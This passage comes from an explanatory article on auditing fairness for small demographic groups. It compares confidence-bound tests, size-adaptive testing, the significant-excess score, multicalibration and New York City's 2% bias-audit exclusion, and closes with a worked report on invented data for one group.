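The second objection is easy to answer, because Kearns and colleagues define $\alpha$ as a share of the population. An auditor who uses population figures instead of sample proportions can recruit extra members of a group without changing its weight. The first objection remains, because the model still has to meet only a much lower standard for a group that makes up 1% of the population.

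Himmelreich and colleagues draw three criteria from cases like this:

- Minimal justice: the standard should be no lower for disadvantaged groups than for others.
- Consistent conceptualisation: a measure should apply one idea of fairness without exceptions. A measure of equality fails this if it tolerates severe discrimination against a small enough number of people.
- Incentive compatibility: developers should not be able to improve their score by collecting less data or by making predictions they know to be wrong.

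### Who has to prove what

Their own proposal sets a fixed standard $c$, such as 70% agreement, and tests every group against it. This treats fairness as everyone getting enough, instead of everyone getting the same. For a group with a measured rate $m$ from $n$ comparisons, they calculate two bounds:

$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

The optimist's test treats the model as adequate unless some group's upper bound is below $c$. The pessimist's test treats it as inadequate unless every group's lower bound is above $c$. Each bound is a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

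| Independent comparisons | Measured agreement | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 78% | 82% |

With a standard of 70%, the model passes both tests for the group with 1,000 comparisons. For the group with 20, it passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. It would fail the optimist's test if it agreed with 10 or fewer of the 20 choices, and pass the pessimist's if it agreed with 17 or more. A result from 11 to 16 doesn't show whether the model meets the standard.

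The formula is unreliable for very small groups. In one of Himmelreich and colleagues' datasets, it gives a group with one member a lower bound of −11% accuracy. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values, and would give bounds of about 62% and 91% for 16 agreements out of 20. The comparisons must also be independent, so a developer should use the effective sample size when each person makes several comparisons. The developer should also check that a fixed standard is achievable for the group, since no model can reach 70% accuracy for a group that splits 65 to 35 on every comparison.

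The two tests give developers different incentives. Under the optimist's test, a developer who has no data on a group can never fail because of that group, and extra data can only expose problems. Himmelreich and colleagues concede this, but found that scores on the test generally rose when they added data on the weakest group, because the models improved. That evidence is weak because the accuracy figures included people whose data the models were trained on, so some of the rise could be memorisation.

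The pessimist's test gives developers a strong reason to collect data, but they need a lot of it to pass. Suppose 30 groups each have a true agreement rate of 80% and supply 20 comparisons. Each group has a 41% chance of reaching the required 17 agreements, so the chance that all 30 do is practically zero. Developers would need about 300 independent comparisons from each group to give the model a 90% chance of passing.

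Testing many groups affects the two presumptions differently. The optimist's test needs a correction for multiple tests, because if 30 groups were all exactly at the standard, it would wrongly fail at least one of them more than three times in four. A claim that every group meets the standard needs no correction, because it already fails if any one group's lower bound is below the standard.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's presumption may suit uses where mistakes do serious harm. A more general rule would be that whoever makes a claim has to support it. A developer who advertises that a model works well for Indigenous women should have to pass the pessimist's test for that group, and a critic who says that the model fails them should have to show that the upper bound is too low. If neither can, the verdict should be "not known". The developer should then pay for more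 data, because it can usually afford to and the group usually can't.

### A test that changes with the group's size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* instead tests whether a group's rate of favourable decisions differs from everyone else's by more than chance would explain. The method sorts people into four cells by whether they belong to the group and whether the model's decision favoured them. If every cell has at least 30 people, it calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the gap between the two rates. Otherwise it uses Bayesian inference with a flat prior, which treats every combination of cell sizes as equally plausible. In either case, the gap counts as a violation if its 95% interval excludes zero.

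The table compares the two intervals for a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a high income. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Group | Members tested | Ordinary interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
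| All Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The ordinary interval for the two girls is absurdly narrow, at about one point wide. The model predicted a high income for neither of them, so the formula treats the group's rate as exactly zero. The Bayesian interval is much more sensible, but with only two people it depends largely on the prior. The flat prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary girl with a high predicted income and one without, which raises the group's estimated rate to 25%, above everyone else's rate of about 20%. With a prior taken from the training data, the interval runs from −23.6 to 3.7.

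The method can also show in advance which groups are too small to test. If 30% of all people get an unfavourable decision, a group of ten needs at least six such decisions to count as disadvantaged, and if half of all people do, it needs at least nine. If 90% do, a group needs at least 35 members to count as disadvantaged, even when all of them get an unfavourable decision.

The paper compared this test with a fixed limit of 10 points on 20 random divisions of data about criminal defendants. For one small group, the fixed limit showed a violation in about half of the divisions, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result in all 20. Kearns and colleagues' measure did no better than a fixed limit, because no value of $\gamma$ separated the groups with significant gaps from the rest.

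The method still assumes that the model is fair, and it gives the same result, "no significant violation", for a group of two people as for a group of 2,000 with no gap. A developer who uses it should instead report "not known" for any group too small to produce a significant result.

### Counting only what chance cannot explain

A significance test gives the same result for a gap whose interval barely excludes zero as for a very large gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* replaces the test with a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. For example, the gap between Black and White raters on the "lynching tree" conversation has an interval from 7 to 61 points, so its significant excess is 7 points.

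The paper also uses this idea in a training method, SAFER, which adds a penalty for gaps between groups but nearly removes it for any gap smaller than about two standard errors. SAFER treats this threshold as fixed at each training step, so the model can reduce the penalty only by narrowing the gap, not by making the estimate noisier.

The paper compared methods on census data where groups averaged about 20 people, using settings that cut the average excess by at least half. It measured log loss, the same kind of penalty that trains a reward model, where lower is better. SAFER had a log loss of 0.383, compared with 0.411 for a method that penalised every gap. On four other datasets, SAFER's advantage was smaller, between 0.001 and 0.009.

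The clearest result came from a German credit dataset with 500 training cases divided among 32 groups, where almost no gap was statistically significant. As the researchers increased the weight of the penalty, SAFER's log loss stayed at about 0.53. When they removed the threshold, the method also penalized gaps that could be due to chance, and its log loss rose to 0.69, no better than giving everyone a 50% chance.

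As a measure of fairness, however, the significant excess has much the same weakness as the optimist's test. A group with little data has a wide interval and usually scores zero, so a developer can improve the score by collecting less data. The paper acknowledges that a real gap in a small group can go uncertified, and that SAFER then does little to reduce it. Averaging over groups also lets a developer improve the score by adding tiny groups. If two groups out of ten have an excess of 5 points and the rest have none, the average is 1 point, but adding 90 tiny groups with no measurable excess lowers it to 0.1. A developer should publish the excess for each group along with its interval. Nobody has yet tested the method on reward models. All five datasets concern decisions about people, such as credit decisions.

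### Multicalibration

Agreement rates don't account for how confident a reward model is. A model is calibrated if raters choose answer A about 70% of the time when the model gives A a 70% chance of being chosen, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, including overlapping groups.

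In the earlier example, 90% of raters chose answer A 70% of the time, and the other 10% chose it 5% of the time. A pooled model that predicts 63.5% for everyone is calibrated overall but badly wrong for the minority. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm searches the list for a group and a range of predictions where the average prediction is off by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, shifts those predictions towards the truth, and repeats until it finds no more. In this example, the predictions would end near 5% for the minority and 70% for the majority, provided the model knows which group a rater belongs to. They prove that the corrections reduce overall accuracy very little, if at all, and that large corrections improve it.

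The guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. Leaving out constants, the number of examples needed is

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}$$

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so listing more groups adds few examples. Including smaller groups adds many more. Lowering the minimum share from 10% to 1% takes about 32 times as many examples, and lowering it from 10% to 0.1% takes 1,000 times as many. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that there may be too few examples from a small group for the guarantee to be meaningful.

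Later algorithms need less data, but group size still matters. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error, and that no method can do fundamentally better when the list of groups may grow as the permitted error shrinks. The paper multiplies each group's error by its share, as Kearns and colleagues did. A permitted error of 1% therefore allows predictions for a group with a 2% share to be wrong by 50 percentage points on average. Limiting that group's average error to 5 points requires a permitted error of 0.1%, and therefore about 1,000 times as many examples. Recruiting more people from the group until they make up 20% of the sample would achieve the same limit without lowering the permitted error.

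Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, use clusters found in the data instead of a list of demographic groups. Their method gives calibrated predictions even when the clusters overlap too much to separate, but it also assumes that no cluster's share of the data is close to zero.

Calibration is also a poor substitute for agreement. If a developer randomly chooses which answer to label A, a reward model that always predicts a 50% chance that people prefer A is perfectly calibrated for every group but useless for predicting which answer a group prefers. A developer should still check calibration alongside the agreement rate, because it can reveal that a model is overconfident about one group.

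The same technique can correct language models that judge answers in place of people. In *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), the groups are sets of comparisons that share a feature known to bias the judge. Groups of human raters could also be added, but the technique would need enough real choices from each group.

### New York's 2% rule

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited every year. Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and each combination of them. The auditor then divides each category's share by the highest share to get its impact ratio, but may leave out this ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. The city added this exception after public comments on an earlier draft, according to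 the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) from NYC DCWP, the department that wrote the rule.

The rule's own worked example shows what the exception can hide. It has 2,571 applicants, and the table gives some of the combined categories.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 52.2% | 1.000 | 16.0% |
| Black men | 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 | 8.8% |
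| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 45.8% | 0.878 | 0.9% |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 | 0.7% |

American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The only combined category below that level is Native American or Alaska Native women, and the auditor may exclude it. If the auditor does so, the lowest remaining ratio is 0.806. Native American and Alaska Native applicants as a whole make up 1.6% of the data, so the auditor could also leave out the ratio for the whole group.

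Caution about small groups is statistically justified. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90, and the 95% interval for their selection rate corresponds to ratios from about 0.4 to 1.2. But precision depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the applicants. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a category of 1,900 people, even though its selection rate would be accurate to about two percentage points. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, so a category of four people is above 2% and must be included.

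Readers can still work out the ratio for a category excluded under this exception, because the auditor must publish the number of applicants in it and their selection rate. The auditor must also publish a justification for the exclusion. A better rule would keep every category in the table and require an uncertainty interval for each ratio.

### A report on one small group

The table is an example of a report on one group, with invented data. The developer tested 30 groups of equal size and set a standard of 70% agreement before collecting any comparisons.

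| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Group | Indigenous women |
| Data | 20 raters, each making 10 comparisons from a fixed list of 50 pairs of answers |
| Effective sample size | 105 comparisons, if $\rho$ is 0.1 |
| Agreement with the reward model | 60% (95% interval 51% to 69%) |
| Highest agreement possible | About 80%, since two members agree 68% of the time |
| Agreement for all raters | 72% |
| Partially pooled estimate | 66% (59% to 72%), if true rates vary between groups by 5 points |
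| Lowest rate expected by chance among 30 groups | 63%, if every true rate were 72% |
| Probability of a rate this low if the true rate were 70% | 0.013, or 0.38 after correction for 30 tests |
| **Verdict** | **Not known** |

The group's interval lies entirely below 70%, so a developer who had tested only this group would conclude that the model falls short. After correction for 30 tests, the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. If the developer had named three groups in advance as the most likely to be badly served, the corrected probability would be 0.04 and the verdict would be "below standard". A developer could avoid that verdict by adding groups that nobody is worried about, so the report should state when the developer fixed the list and why each group is on it.

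Several of the other methods would have missed this group. If Indigenous women make up 1% of the population, Kearns and colleagues' measure multiplies that share by their 12-point gap to give 0.0012. Even if the model never agreed with them, the result would be 0.0072, still under a limit of 0.01. Under a rule like New York's, an auditor could leave out the comparison if the group also made up 1% of the data.

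A result of "not known" should lead to a follow-up study with new raters. Because the study would test only one group, it would need no correction for multiple tests. If the true rate is 60%, 26 new raters making ten comparisons each would give an 80% chance of confirming that the model falls short. But a group chosen for its low score probably has a true rate somewhat above the measured one. If the true rate is 65%, the study would need about 100 raters. Until the follow-up is done, the developer should not claim that the model serves Indigenous women adequately.
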